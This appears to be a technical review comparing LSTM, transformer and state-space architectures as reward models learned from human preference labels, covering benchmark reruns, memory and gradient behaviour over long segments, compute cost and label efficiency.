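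These comparisons don't isolate the effect of importance weighting. The two-stream models separate states from actions, and at least PrefIntra and the full model have more layers than the standard Preference Transformer, so a difference in score could come from any of these changes. The comparison also lacks an LSTM with importance weights, so we can't tell whether weighting would have made the LSTM competitive.

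The rerun also casts doubt on the LSTM results. On the medium play maze, the LSTM scores 15.4 ± 5.2 in the rerun, compared with 62.9 ± 6.0 in Kim and colleagues' original experiment. The Preference Transformer scores 67.1 in the rerun and 70.1 in the original. Both experiments used 100 queries on this maze, so the number of labels can't explain the LSTM's lower score. *PrefMMT* attributes the LSTM's poor results to difficulty with complex, long-range dependencies, but a limitation of the architecture should have affected both experiments. Differences in implementation or training settings seem a likelier cause of the 47-point drop, and they could have affected the LSTM on other datasets too.

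In all three groups, policies trained on the full model's reward scored higher than those trained on the task reward, even though the benchmark measures the task reward. A learned reward can evidently be easier for an offline algorithm to use than the true one, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has recovered people's preferences more accurately.

A more direct test is to have the models predict human answers to new queries. *PrefMMT* did this with 50 pairs of trajectories unseen in training, on the four tasks where another model's policy had outperformed PrefMMT's. PrefMMT's predictions correlated with the human answers better than the Preference Transformer's on three tasks and better than the Markovian network's on the fourth. The test left out the LSTM because its policy hadn't performed best on any of those tasks. Kim and colleagues don't report prediction accuracy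 on new queries either, so both papers compare the LSTM and the Preference Transformer only through the policies trained with them.

### A better-tuned Markovian model

Hejna and Sadigh question whether the earlier Markovian baseline was strong enough. They retrained a Markovian reward model on Kim and colleagues' human labels for the eight locomotion and Robosuite datasets. They tuned it carefully and augmented the data by training on shorter pieces of the labelled segments. They used the same offline algorithm and five runs, but copied the LSTM and Preference Transformer scores from the original paper.

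| Dataset | Markovian, original | Markovian, retrained | Preference Transformer, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 84.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.8 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 69.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 72.1 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 71.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.3 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 110.1 |
| Lift cube, one operator | 84.8 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 91.8 |
| Lift cube, six operators | 91.0 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 86.8 |
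| Move can, one operator | 68.0 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 69.7 |
| Move can, six operators | 47.5 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 50.5 |

The retrained model averages 87.8 on locomotion, compared with 62.4 for the original Markovian network and 83.7 for the Preference Transformer. On Robosuite, it averages 79.7, compared with 72.8 for the original network and 74.7 for the Preference Transformer. Retraining the same kind of network raised its locomotion score by 25 points, about twice the gap between the LSTM and the Preference Transformer on those tasks.

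Hejna and Sadigh's own method, Inverse Preference Learning, also does well, although the reward it implies is Markovian. It averages 79.1 on locomotion and 79.3 on Robosuite. It beats the Preference Transformer's reported scores on five of the eight datasets, the same five as the retrained Markovian model. Its scores also vary less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 9.1 for the Preference Transformer and 13.9 for the LSTM.

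These results don't prove that Markovian models are better, since the history-dependent models didn't get the same tuning. Hejna and Sadigh say that their augmentation can't be applied to history-dependent models. Cutting off the start of a segment can change all the later rewards in such a model, but the training segments are already cut from longer recordings, so cutting them further doesn't create a new kind of problem. It might even teach the model to depend less on where a segment starts. A fair comparison could at least tune the learning rate and training time of all three reward models equally. In a separate test, Hejna and Sadigh found that training a Markovian reward model for too few or too many steps led to worse policies.

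The retrained model does show that these eight datasets offer little evidence that a reward has to depend on history. Their study doesn't include AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer has its clearest lead. The *PrefMMT* rerun does, and its Markovian network averaged only 17.3 there. But none of the three studies tuned a Markovian model as carefully on AntMaze, so the transformer's clearest lead still hasn't been tested against a strong baseline.

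### Models trained on returns

Researchers who study delayed rewards, such as Early and colleagues, train models on one number for a whole episode or sequence. The models used in this research include both recurrent networks and transformers.

*RUDDER* (2018) trains an LSTM to predict an episode's return and defines the reward at each step as the change from the previous prediction. The method resembles Early and colleagues' embedding-space LSTM and can assign rewards before a game ends. It remains a standard baseline, and *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) compares a version with 16 hidden units against a method that identifies causal links explicitly. That version disables the LSTM's forget and output gates, so its memory cell can only accumulate information. This comparison is between a learned LSTM and a structural method, so it provides little evidence about how an LSTM compares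 with a transformer.

*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same transformer as Kim and colleagues. The main difference in the score is that Tang and colleagues' importance weights add up to the number of steps instead of one. With uniform attention, each weight is 1 and the model becomes a plain sum, which the Preference Transformer's attention layer can't produce. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and observed sequence reward.

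They tested the model on five simulated control tasks, with a label after every 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps. A formula computed each label from hidden step rewards $r_t$ in one of three ways:

- SumSquare adds up $|r_t|\,r_t$ over the steps, so large rewards count for more.
- SquareSum adds up the rewards first, then multiplies the total by its own absolute value.
- Max weights each reward in proportion to $e^{\beta r_t}$, so the highest rewards dominate when $\beta$ is large.

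Tang and colleagues report that their transformer model consistently outperformed the baselines, which included a policy trained directly on the delayed reward, a method that learns its own additional reward, and a method that estimates value from sequences of behaviour. All of these differ from the transformer in more than the encoder.

The three formulas also test different things. SumSquare doesn't require importance weights, because $|r_t|\,r_t$ depends only on the current state and action, so a Markovian model with equal weights can represent it exactly. SquareSum multiplies every reward by the size of the total. Importance weights can't do this because their sum is fixed, but history-dependent rewards can, if each step's reward is the change in the signed square of the running total. Only Max directly matches the idea that some moments should count for more than others. Running an LSTM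 with and without importance weights on SquareSum and Max labels would separate the effect of the encoder from that of the weighting under known conditions, before anyone spent time on human labels.

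## How the two architectures handle long segments

Kim and colleagues and *PrefMMT* both used 100-step segments in their preference experiments, and Early and colleagues trained their LSTMs on the returns of episodes with up to 500 steps. Any claim about how these models would handle 1,000 steps is therefore an inference, either from the equations or from experiments in which the same kinds of network chose actions.

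The length of a segment matters less than how far back the reward depends on past steps. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward memory length as the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ observations predict the expected reward as well as the full history does. For a Markovian reward, it is at most 1. In the Timer task it is 51, because a model has to detect whether more than 50 steps have passed. In the key task it can be the whole episode, because one early visit to the key zone is enough to affect later rewards.

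### How far the learning signal travels

Suppose the agent visits the key zone at step 1 and reaches the treasure at step 101. To learn the connection, training has to use the error at step 101 to adjust how the network processed step 1. In an LSTM, this signal has to pass back through every step in between. If we ignore the cell's influence on later gates, the effect of the cell at step $t$ on the cell $n$ steps later is the product of the forget gates:

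$$\frac{\partial c_{t+n}}{\partial c_t}=f_{t+1}f_{t+2}\cdots f_{t+n}.$$

The table shows this product when the gate has the same value at every step.

| Forget gate | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same product gives the fraction of the stored content that survives, so the learning signal and the stored content fade by the same factor. In a GRU, $1-u_t$ replaces the forget gate.

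A trained LSTM can avoid most of this decay by keeping its forget gate close to 1 whenever nothing relevant happens. The gate of 0.99995 in the hand-made solution to the key task would keep 96% of the memory after 1,000 steps. Learning such a high value is difficult because, with small random weights and no bias, the forget gate starts at about 0.5. Engineers often start its bias at 1, which raises the gate to 0.73, but only 4% of the signal then survives ten steps. The network therefore has to learn from shorter dependencies first, which can push the gate up until longer ones become learnable. If the key and the treasure were always 100 steps apart, the network would have no shorter dependency to start from.

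The signal can also grow out of control, because the hidden state affects the next step's gates and candidate, and these effects can multiply over many steps. Ni and colleagues report that about 30% of their runs with LSTM agents produced invalid gradients in one task with a memory length of 1,000. This is a typical symptom of exploding gradients, although they don't diagnose the cause.

Attention links the treasure step directly to the key step, however far apart they are. The signal's strength depends on the attention weight, which is small at first. In the Preference Transformer's causal layer, the last of 100 steps attends to 200 vectors. If the weights start roughly equal, each vector gets 0.5% of the weight, about as much as a forget gate of 0.95 leaves of the signal after 100 steps. With 1,000 steps, each vector gets 0.05%, whereas the LSTM's signal would have vanished.

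The untrained transformer's signal is also about equally strong for near and distant steps. This matters because Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates. This rescaling can compensate for gradients that are small everywhere, but it can't restore a distant step's contribution when nearby steps dominate the same gradient.

Early and colleagues suspect that negative reward predictions, rather than gradient decay, caused many LSTM runs to get stuck on Lunar Lander, their longest task. The task's true rewards were never negative, but the stuck models predicted more negative rewards than the successful ones and had to make other rewards larger to reach the right total. An output function that discouraged negative rewards helped, but some runs still got stuck. Training was unreliable on this task, but the results don't establish that length was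 the reason.

### A fixed-size memory or access to every step

An LSTM's memory stays the same size however long the segment is. A memory of two numbers was enough for Early and colleagues' five main tasks, but some preferences require much more. Suppose people watch a cleaning robot in a room with 100 tiles and prefer clips in which it reaches tiles it hasn't cleaned yet. The reward for entering a tile depends on whether the robot has been there before, so the model has to remember one bit for each tile, or 100 bits. An LSTM could store these in about 100 memory cells. A smaller one would have to pack several bits into each cell, which is harder to learn and more sensitive to small errors.

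A transformer can check whether a tile is new by comparing it with the tiles at all earlier steps. Its storage grows with the length of the segment. The Preference Transformer's causal layer stores 51,200 numbers for 100 steps and 512,000 for 1,000.

But access to every step doesn't guarantee that attention will pick out the right one. The weights have to sum to one, so a relevant step competes with more irrelevant steps as the segment gets longer. If one step has an attention score $m$ points above all the others, and the others have equal scores, its weight among $n$ steps is

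$$\frac{e^m}{e^m+n-1}.$$

With a lead of 5 points, the step gets 60% of the attention among 100 steps but only 13% among 1,000.

| Lead in attention score | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 7.3 | 94% | 60% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

To keep the same weight, the lead has to grow by about 2.3 points each time the number of steps increases tenfold. A model trained on long segments could learn a larger lead, so dilution doesn't set a fixed limit on length. Dilution is more of a problem when a model trained on 100-step segments is used to label longer ones. If the model's reward for the treasure is proportional to its attention on the key, a reward of 1 at 60% attention falls to 0.22 at 13%.

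The effect is stronger in the Preference Transformer's causal layer because it has separate vectors for states and actions. If only the state vector at the key step stands out, with an attention score 5 higher than every other vector's, it gets 43% of the attention in a 100-step segment and 7% in a 1,000-step segment.

The layer that produces the importance weights has one vector per step, so the percentages in the table apply to it directly. Suppose two clips are identical except that a robot falls over at one step in one of them. The fall has a reward of −3, and every other reward is 0. If the fall has an importance weight of 60%, the model predicts a probability of 0.86 that a person prefers the clip without the fall. If the weight is 13%, the probability is 0.60. An LSTM that adds up its rewards predicts 0.95, because the fall lowers the score by 3 in a segment of any length.

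Dilution can also be appropriate, since a brief stumble might decide a person's choice between three-second clips but hardly matter between half-minute ones. No experiment on these reward models has tested which behaviour better fits people's judgements of longer clips.

### Computing cost

An LSTM needs $H$ updates for a segment of $H$ steps, and each update depends on the previous one. A processor can therefore run many segments in parallel, but not the steps within a segment. A transformer can process all the steps of a segment at once during training, but it compares every vector with every other. With two vectors per step, this makes $(2H)^2$ comparisons per attention head, which is 40,000 for 100 steps and 4 million for 1,000. The causal restriction makes about half of these unnecessary, but the number still grows with the square of the length.

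At 100 steps, comparing vectors is a small part of the computation. If the causal layer has a feed-forward network of the usual width, applying the layer's weight matrices takes about 786,000 multiplications per vector, while computing the attention scores and averaging the values takes about 102,000. The attention calculation is larger only beyond about 770 steps.

Memory can run out sooner. With four heads in the causal layer and one in the preference attention layer, a 100-step segment produces 170,000 attention weights. A batch of 256 queries contains 512 segments, and storing their weights as four-byte numbers takes about 0.35 gigabytes. With 1,000-step segments, the same batch would take 35 gigabytes, but the graphics card that Kim and colleagues used has only 11 gigabytes. A smaller batch would solve this, as would newer software that computes attention without storing the whole matrix.

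In the original experiments, Early and colleagues needed up to two hours to train a reward model on the 100-step tasks and up to eight hours on Lunar Lander, but the Lunar Lander models were also larger and had nearly twice as many training episodes. These times don't show which network needs less compute.

The computation needed to label a dataset depends partly on the implementation. An LSTM that runs through an episode needs one update per label. A transformer that processes each 100-step window from scratch makes 40,000 comparisons per head in the causal layer for every label. If the model has only one causal layer, 200 comparisons per head would be enough, because the label depends only on the attention from the last position.

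Skipping some steps can also reduce computation on long sequences. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that fits a trajectory's return using the rewards of a random subset of its steps. A Markovian model could compute 50 of 1,000 rewards and multiply their sum by 20 to estimate the total, with some random error. An LSTM would save little because it must still update its state at the skipped steps. A transformer with one causal layer and no importance weights would need at most 100,000 comparisons per head for 50 sampled steps, compared with 4 million for the whole segment.

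### Tracking a switch

Long segments are especially difficult when the reward depends on a state that keeps changing. In the Push Switch problem, every press flips a switch and each step has a value $v$. The reward is $v$ if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. If the switch starts off and is pressed at steps 3, 40, 41 and 90, it is on during steps 3 to 39 and 41 to 89. Removing the press at step 3 would reverse the state from that step onward.

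One LSTM cell can track this switch. Let $p_t$ be 1 when there is a press and 0 otherwise, and choose

$$f_t=\operatorname{sig}(10-20p_t),\quad i_t=\operatorname{sig}(20p_t-40h_{t-1}-10),\quad o_t=\operatorname{sig}(10),\quad \tilde c_t=\tanh(10).$$

Without a press, the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays closed, so the cell keeps its value. A press erases the old value. If the switch was off, $h_{t-1}$ is 0, so the input gate opens and the cell becomes 1. If it was on, $h_{t-1}$ is 0.76, so the input gate stays closed and the cell becomes 0. This doesn't depend on the number of earlier presses, so it works as well after 1,000 steps as after 10, apart from a small leak through the gates.

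LSTMs can learn such a solution on short sequences. Early and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of 10 to 20 steps, labelled each with its return and trained LSTMs whose states held two numbers. The instance-space LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.262 for the return and 0.021 for single rewards, while the embedding-space LSTM had errors of 0.663 and 0.206. The Markovian network failed, as expected. The experiment didn't include a transformer, longer sequences or preference labels.

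A transformer that averages over the past computes an average of 0.04 for the four presses in the example after 100 steps, and would compute 0.03 for three. The rest of the network has to output 0 at 0.04, the full reward at 0.03 and 0 again at 0.02. For 100 steps, this function is a zigzag with up to 100 bends and a slope of 100 times the reward, and for 1,000 steps both figures are ten times larger. A feed-forward network with about a thousand units could represent the 100-step zigzag, but it would have to learn from the labels that each additional press switches the output between 0 and the full reward.

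The difficulty comes specifically from the flipping. If the switch had separate "on" and "off" buttons, its state would depend only on the last press. Attention could find that press by scoring presses above other steps and later presses above earlier ones. Another of Early and colleagues' toy problems has a dial that moves up or down by a given amount at each step. Its position is the sum of these movements, and a transformer can compute this sum in the same way as the charge in the Charger task.

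The switch is a simple reward machine, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them and assigning rewards. The rules depend on events, such as "the button was pressed", that a separate function detects. A designer who knows the relevant events and rules could use a reward machine to track the state exactly over any number of steps. A recurrent network also updates its state at each step, but it can learn the events and rules from data.

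### What a fixed number of layers rules out

It is possible to prove that some transformers can't track the switch over arbitrarily long sequences. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The number of layers and the weights stay the same as the sequence gets longer.
- All attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$ for some fixed number $B$.
- The other parts of the network can enlarge a small change only by a limited factor.

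Under these assumptions, no vector can receive more than $e^{2B}/n$ of the attention among $n$ vectors. Adding or removing one early press therefore changes the first layer's output at the last step by at most a constant divided by $n$. In a causal transformer, the press has a larger effect on the steps soon after it, and later layers can carry that effect to the last step, but each further layer multiplies the bound by only about $\log n$. For any fixed number of layers, the effect on the final output still shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. But the true reward changes from 0 to $v$, so on long enough sequences the network must get some rewards wrong.

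This result doesn't establish the length at which errors begin, and real transformers can violate its assumptions. A position code can give later steps higher attention scores, and layer normalisation can turn a very small difference into a large one. The proof doesn't rule anything out for segments with a fixed maximum length, since a network can be large enough to handle that length.

More layers also help. In the first layer, each step could combine its own effect on the switch with that of the step before. In the second layer, it could combine this result with the one from two steps earlier, and in the third, with the one from four steps earlier. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps and ten for 1,000. The standard Preference Transformer has one causal layer, and the version that learned double backflips has three.

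Complexity theory suggests a further limit on transformers when the state depends on the order of events. Suppose a robot repeatedly swaps five cups, a viewer cares which cup hides the ball, and the model receives only the list of swaps. Simple circuits of fixed depth can simulate a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision. These circuits can work out whether a number of presses is odd or even. Most researchers believe, but nobody has proved, that they can't track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. If they can't, the transformer can't either. A recurrent network only has to store the current arrangement and update it after each swap.

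Both theoretical limits concern what a network can represent, but a reward model also has to learn the rule and apply it to segments longer than those it was trained on. The Preference Transformer learns a separate position code for each step number, so training on 100-step segments leaves it with no trained code for step 101. Codes based on the distance between steps would avoid this gap, although attention would still become diluted. An LSTM can run for any number of steps, but its state may drift to values that it never reached in training. For example, if it counts steps, then after step 100 its head receives counts that did not occur in training. In Early and colleagues' four tasks in the square, the training and test episodes all had 100 steps, so the results don't measure how well the LSTMs handle longer ones.

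### Agents that had to remember for 1,500 steps

Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers over much longer histories, but as agents rather than reward models. They separated memory from credit assignment, which long tasks often require together. Memory means using an old observation, while credit assignment means working out which action led to a later reward. The length of credit assignment is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives.

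The memory test was a T-shaped maze. The agent learns at the first step which of two goals is correct, walks down a long corridor and has to choose that goal at the end. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor, which gives it immediate feedback about walking, but it has to remember the goal. A perfect agent earns 1, and one that walks correctly but guesses the goal earns 0.5 on average. Both networks used vectors of 128 numbers, could receive the whole history, and trained until they converged or reached 10 million steps, with ten runs each.

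The transformer agents solved the maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps and scored below 0.5. An agent that had only forgotten the goal could still guess and score about 0.5, so these agents were probably walking badly as well. This suggests that training broke down more generally, so the 250-step result does not measure how much an LSTM can store.

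The transformer's advantage was much smaller in a task with images. The agent saw a colour at the start, collected apples for a while and then had to choose the matching colour. Beyond 120 steps, the transformer agents chose correctly slightly more often than the LSTM agents, but both were close to the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The transformer agents also collected more apples, but collecting apples didn't require long memory.

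To test credit assignment, Ni and colleagues changed the maze so that the agent had to take one step in the opposite direction to find out which goal was correct. The benefit of that step came only at the end. Both kinds of agent failed when the delay reached 250 steps, even though the transformer had remembered the goal for 1,500 steps in the original maze. Transformers helped with delays of around 100 steps, and extra layers improved results up to about that length but not beyond. A task with a key and a door gave similar results.

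The memory result is more relevant to reward models than the credit assignment result. The agents learned through temporal-difference learning, which passes information about later rewards back through estimates of future value, whereas a reward model learns directly from labels on whole segments. Ni and colleagues explicitly left out methods that train transformers to predict rewards, so their experiments don't show whether such a model could trace a preference back over 250 steps. The memory test also required agents to remember only a single fact and gave them much more training data than a few hundred comparisons provide.

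Standard benchmarks built on MuJoCo, the simulator behind the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, require very little memory. The transformer's lead over the LSTM on the Hopper datasets is therefore weak evidence that it has better long-range memory. People's judgements could introduce longer dependencies into these tasks, but no experiment has measured their length.

Transformer agents remained difficult to train after this study. Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL*, describe them as unstable and needing a lot of data when they learn while acting. Their method trains a simpler agent first, has the transformer imitate it, and then lets the transformer continue learning on its own. This cut training time by up to half on tasks with images. Part of the instability comes from the data changing as the agent learns, so a reward model trained on fixed segments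 and labels should be less affected.

### State-space models and newer recurrent networks

State-space models combine a fixed-size memory with parallel training. In a common form, each layer updates its state by

$$h_t=a_t\odot h_{t-1}+b_t,$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current input but not on the previous state. Some newer recurrent networks have the same form. A GRU takes it, for example, if its update gate and candidate no longer depend on $h_{t-1}$.

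This restriction allows updates to be combined before the state they act on has been computed. An update with $(a_1,b_1)$ followed by one with $(a_2,b_2)$ is equivalent to a single update with $(a_2a_1,\;a_2b_1+b_2)$. A processor can therefore combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and process 100 steps in about 7 rounds or 1,000 in about 10. An ordinary LSTM needs 100 or 1,000 updates in sequence because its gates depend on the previous state. When labelling an episode, a state-space model needs only one update per new step, like an LSTM.

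An old input's effect still decays, because it is multiplied by $a_t$ at every step. If $a_t$ is always 0.95, only 0.6% of the effect is left after 100 steps. But $a_t$ can depend on the input, so the model can learn to keep it close to 1 when nothing relevant happens.

The restriction can also make the switch harder to track. Suppose someone presses the button at every step and nothing else in the input changes, so $a$ and $b$ stay constant. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, the state moves steadily towards a fixed value and can't keep alternating between "on" and "off". With $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, for example, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. If $a=1$, the state counts the presses, and the rest of the network again needs a zigzag function to convert the count to "on" or "off". Mamba, a widely used state-space model, keeps factors like $a$ between 0 and 1.

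Allowing negative factors solves this problem. Setting $a=-1$ and $b=1$ for a press switches the state between 0 and 1, and setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ otherwise leaves it unchanged. A single number can then track the switch, and the calculation can still run in parallel.

Published examples of state-space models trained on human comparisons of behaviour are hard to find, so their advantages as reward models are still theoretical. The key task and the switch would make a good first test. A scripted teacher could compare segments of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and an LSTM, a transformer and a state-space model could each be trained on the same number of labels. Varying the time between the key and the treasure separately from segment length would show whether a model fails because it doesn't retain information about the key or because it has more steps to process.

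## How many labels each architecture needs

Kim and colleagues suspect that preference-based learning needs so much human feedback because it usually assumes that rewards are Markovian and that all timesteps have equal weight. If they are right, a reward model without these assumptions should need fewer labels. Their transformer scored higher than the LSTM on most datasets, but they trained every model with only one number of labels per dataset, so their results don't show how quickly either model improves with more labels.

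### Labels, recorded steps and environment steps

Claims about efficient learning can refer to three quantities. Human labels are the answers people give, and they take human time. Recorded steps are the states and actions those answers cover. Environment steps are the actions an agent takes while learning a policy, and they take time on a simulator or robot. Zelezetsky and colleagues mean environment steps when they describe transformer agents as needing a lot of data. The number of environment steps an agent needs does not directly determine how many comparisons a transformer reward model needs.

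| Experiment | Labels | Recorded steps covered | Environment steps in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, medium maze | 100 comparisons | up to 20,000 | none (offline) |
| Kim and colleagues, large maze | 1,000 comparisons | up to 200,000 | none (offline) |
| Kim and colleagues, double backflip | 300 comparisons | up to 60,000 | 30,000 by the last round of labels |
| Early and colleagues, tasks in the square | 5,000 returns | 500,000 | 40,000 |
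| Early and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 9,762 returns | up to 4.9 million | up to 400,000 |

### What the comparisons cost

Kim and colleagues drew queries at random from each dataset. They report that labelling took at most ten minutes per dataset, except for two groups that took one to two hours. The last column shows these times divided by the number of queries.

| Datasets | Queries each | Reported time | Seconds per query |
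|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 100 | up to 10 minutes | up to 6 |
| AntMaze, large | 1,000 | 1–2 hours | 3.6–7.2 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 500 | up to 10 minutes | up to 1.2 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 100 | 1–2 hours | 36–72 |
| Robosuite, one operator | 100 | up to 10 minutes | up to 6 |
| Robosuite, six operators | 500 | up to 10 minutes | up to 1.2 |

The AntMaze times are plausible, since the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study took three to five seconds per query. But nobody can compare two three-second clips in 1.2 seconds unless the video is sped up. The paper may have swapped the times for the two locomotion groups, although that wouldn't explain the Robosuite figure. At the rate for the large mazes, 500 queries would take 30 to 60 minutes.

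The double backflip took 300 queries, or about 18 to 36 minutes at the same rate. Robots had learned a single backflip in earlier preference-based work. Kim and colleagues also show a triple backflip but give no label count for it.

The researchers saw the behaviour with 300 labels and don't report trying fewer, so the minimum could be lower. The Markovian model's failure on the same task doesn't show how many labels the transformer saved. If that model can't represent the reward, it would fail with any number of labels. An LSTM could represent the reward, so training one on the same 300 labels would be a better test of label efficiency.

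### Comparisons and returns carry different amounts of information

Early and colleagues trained their LSTMs on far more labels, but this doesn't mean that LSTMs need more. A comparison provides at most about 1.6 bits of information, and a return in the Key dataset at most about 4.3, so 100 comparisons provide at most about 160 bits and the 5,000 returns at most about 21,500.

Most comparisons provide less than the maximum amount of information. If a model already predicts an answer with 95% confidence, learning the answer adds only 0.29 bits on average. Once the model has learned the basics, such as preferring a robot that stays upright, many random queries will be this predictable.

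Early and colleagues didn't report results for smaller datasets either, so 5,000 is the number they chose, not a measured requirement. They name three ways their labels differ from human ones: people find comparisons easier to give than returns, can label only a small share of the data, and make mistakes. They tested only the effect of mistakes.

### Parameters per label

The papers don't report parameter counts, so the figures below are estimates based on the layer sizes they do report. All rows except the first are for Hopper, which has 11-dimensional states and three-dimensional actions.

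| Reward model | Estimated parameters | Labels | Parameters per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-connection LSTM, tasks in the square | 5,300 | 5,000 returns | 1 |
| Markovian network | 70,000 | 100 comparisons | 700 |
| LSTM baseline | 22,000–230,000 | 100 comparisons | 220–2,300 |
| Preference Transformer, one causal layer | 950,000 | 100 comparisons | 9,500 |
| Preference Transformer, three causal layers (backflip) | 2.5 million | 300 comparisons | 8,400 |

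The range for the LSTM baseline is wide because Kim and colleagues doubled its hidden dimensions without stating the resulting size. Doubling every layer of the model for the tasks in the square gives 22,000 parameters, and doubling the larger Lunar Lander model gives 81,000. The upper figure of 230,000 is Hejna and Sadigh's count.

The transformer estimates assume a feed-forward network four times as wide as the vectors. In the one-layer model, this network holds more than half the parameters. Hejna and Sadigh's higher count for the transformer is close to the estimate for three layers, so they may have counted a deeper version than the one described for the offline experiments.

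### How a large network can learn from 100 labels

A network with thousands of parameters per label can fit its training labels in many ways. Whether it finds a useful solution depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure.

Each label covers many steps, and the network applies the same weights to all of them. If it raises the reward for a robot that leans forward in one clip, it also raises the reward for similar steps in other clips. The labels on those clips then help to correct any error. But the 20,000 steps in 100 queries provide less information than 20,000 labels would, because neighbouring steps are very similar and each answer constrains only the difference between two segment scores.

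If the reward is a linear function of Hopper's 14 inputs, training has to find only 14 numbers, so 100 labels can be enough. A linear model has less than a one in a trillion chance of fitting 100 labels decided by coin flips, so if it fits 100 real labels, it has almost certainly found a pattern in them. A transformer with a million parameters could probably fit the coin flips as well, so a perfect score on its training labels would be little evidence that it had learned anything general. Testing it on new queries would show whether it had.

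History dependence gives a model more freedom to overfit. At step 100, a Markovian reward for Hopper depends on 14 numbers, while a history-dependent reward can depend on 1,400. A history-dependent model could identify a training clip from its first few steps, then raise or lower all the later rewards to match that clip's label. This would improve its fit to the training data without improving its predictions for other clips.

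Regularisation limits this freedom. Kim and colleagues applied dropout to the transformer's inputs, its attention and the connections around its layers, which discourages the network from relying on one exact combination of features. Their penalty on large weights probably had little effect, because in the usual implementation of AdamW their settings shrink each weight by only about 0.01% over all 10,000 updates.

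Training length also matters. With 100 labels, every query fits into a single batch of 256, so 10,000 updates could mean 10,000 passes through the data. The larger backflip model trained for only 100 passes in each round, which may have been 100 to 200 updates. More updates can still improve the standard model, so 10,000 was apparently not always too many, although training for too long harmed Hejna and Sadigh's Markovian model.

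Early and colleagues set some episodes aside and stopped training when the error on them hadn't fallen for 30 to 50 passes through the training data. They kept the version with the lowest error on those episodes. Choosing when to stop this way is harder with 100 comparisons. If researchers set aside 20 of them and the model predicts 80% correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is 9 percentage points, too large to pick the best stopping point reliably.

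A suitable architecture can also reduce the number of labels needed, because each architecture learns some patterns more easily than others. A transformer may need fewer labels than an LSTM to learn the key task, but more to learn a task with a switch that flips at every press.

### The missing learning curve

Label efficiency is the number of labels a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Measuring it requires a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labels. Neither Kim and colleagues nor *PrefMMT* provides one, so the claim that transformers need fewer labels rests on results at single label counts.

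Suppose a transformer scores 50 with 100 labels and an LSTM scores 25. The LSTM might reach 50 with 200 labels, or it might stay at 25 no matter how many labels it gets. It might even overtake the transformer at 1,000 labels. The scores at 100 labels are consistent with any of these outcomes.

On four datasets, *PrefMMT* reran the original experiment with 100 labels instead of 500 or 1,000. The average score on these datasets was 9.6 points lower for the Preference Transformer and 7.0 points lower for the LSTM. But the average also fell by 12.6 points for policies trained on the task reward, which use no preference labels, so other differences between the two sets of runs are large enough to hide the effect of having fewer labels.

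A proper learning curve wouldn't require new human labels, because each large maze already has 1,000. Researchers could use up to 800 for training and test the models on the other 200. If every model trains in under ten minutes, as the Preference Transformer does on AntMaze, training three reward models at five label counts on five random samples of labels would take less than 13 hours on one graphics card. Predicting the 200 held-out labels would test the reward models directly, without training a policy from each one, which would add about an hour per run.

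### A theoretical advantage for transformers

Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, prove that a transformer can need fewer training examples than a recurrent network, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof concerns an artificial task with sequences of $N$ items. Each item contains a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers and a list of $q$ pointers, $t_{i1},\dots,t_{iq}$, to positions in the sequence. The correct output at position $i$ is

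$$y_i=g(x_{t_{i1}},\dots,x_{t_{iq}}),$$

where $g$ is a function that the network has to learn. For example, a sequence might contain the numbers 3, 8, 1, 5, 9 and the pointers 4, 1, 1, 5, 2. If $g$ simply copies the number at the pointer's position, the outputs are 5, 3, 3, 9, 8. In a simpler version of the task, all items in a sequence have the same pointers, so the output is the same at every position.

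The table shows how many training sequences each network needs.

| Network | Same pointers at every position | Different pointers |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer with at least $q$ attention heads | almost independent of $N$ | almost independent of $N$ |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of $N$ | at least of order $N^c$, for some $c>0$ |
| Feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence | at least of order $Nd$ | at least of order $Nd$ |

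When the pointers differ, a later position might need any of the earlier items, so a recurrent network has to store nearly all of them in its hidden state. The state's size must therefore grow almost in proportion to $N$, and the weights must grow roughly with the square root of $N$. Memorising a small training set takes smaller weights. The proof assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so with too few sequences it produces a network that memorises them. The result covers LSTMs and GRUs, including versions that read the sequence in both directions.

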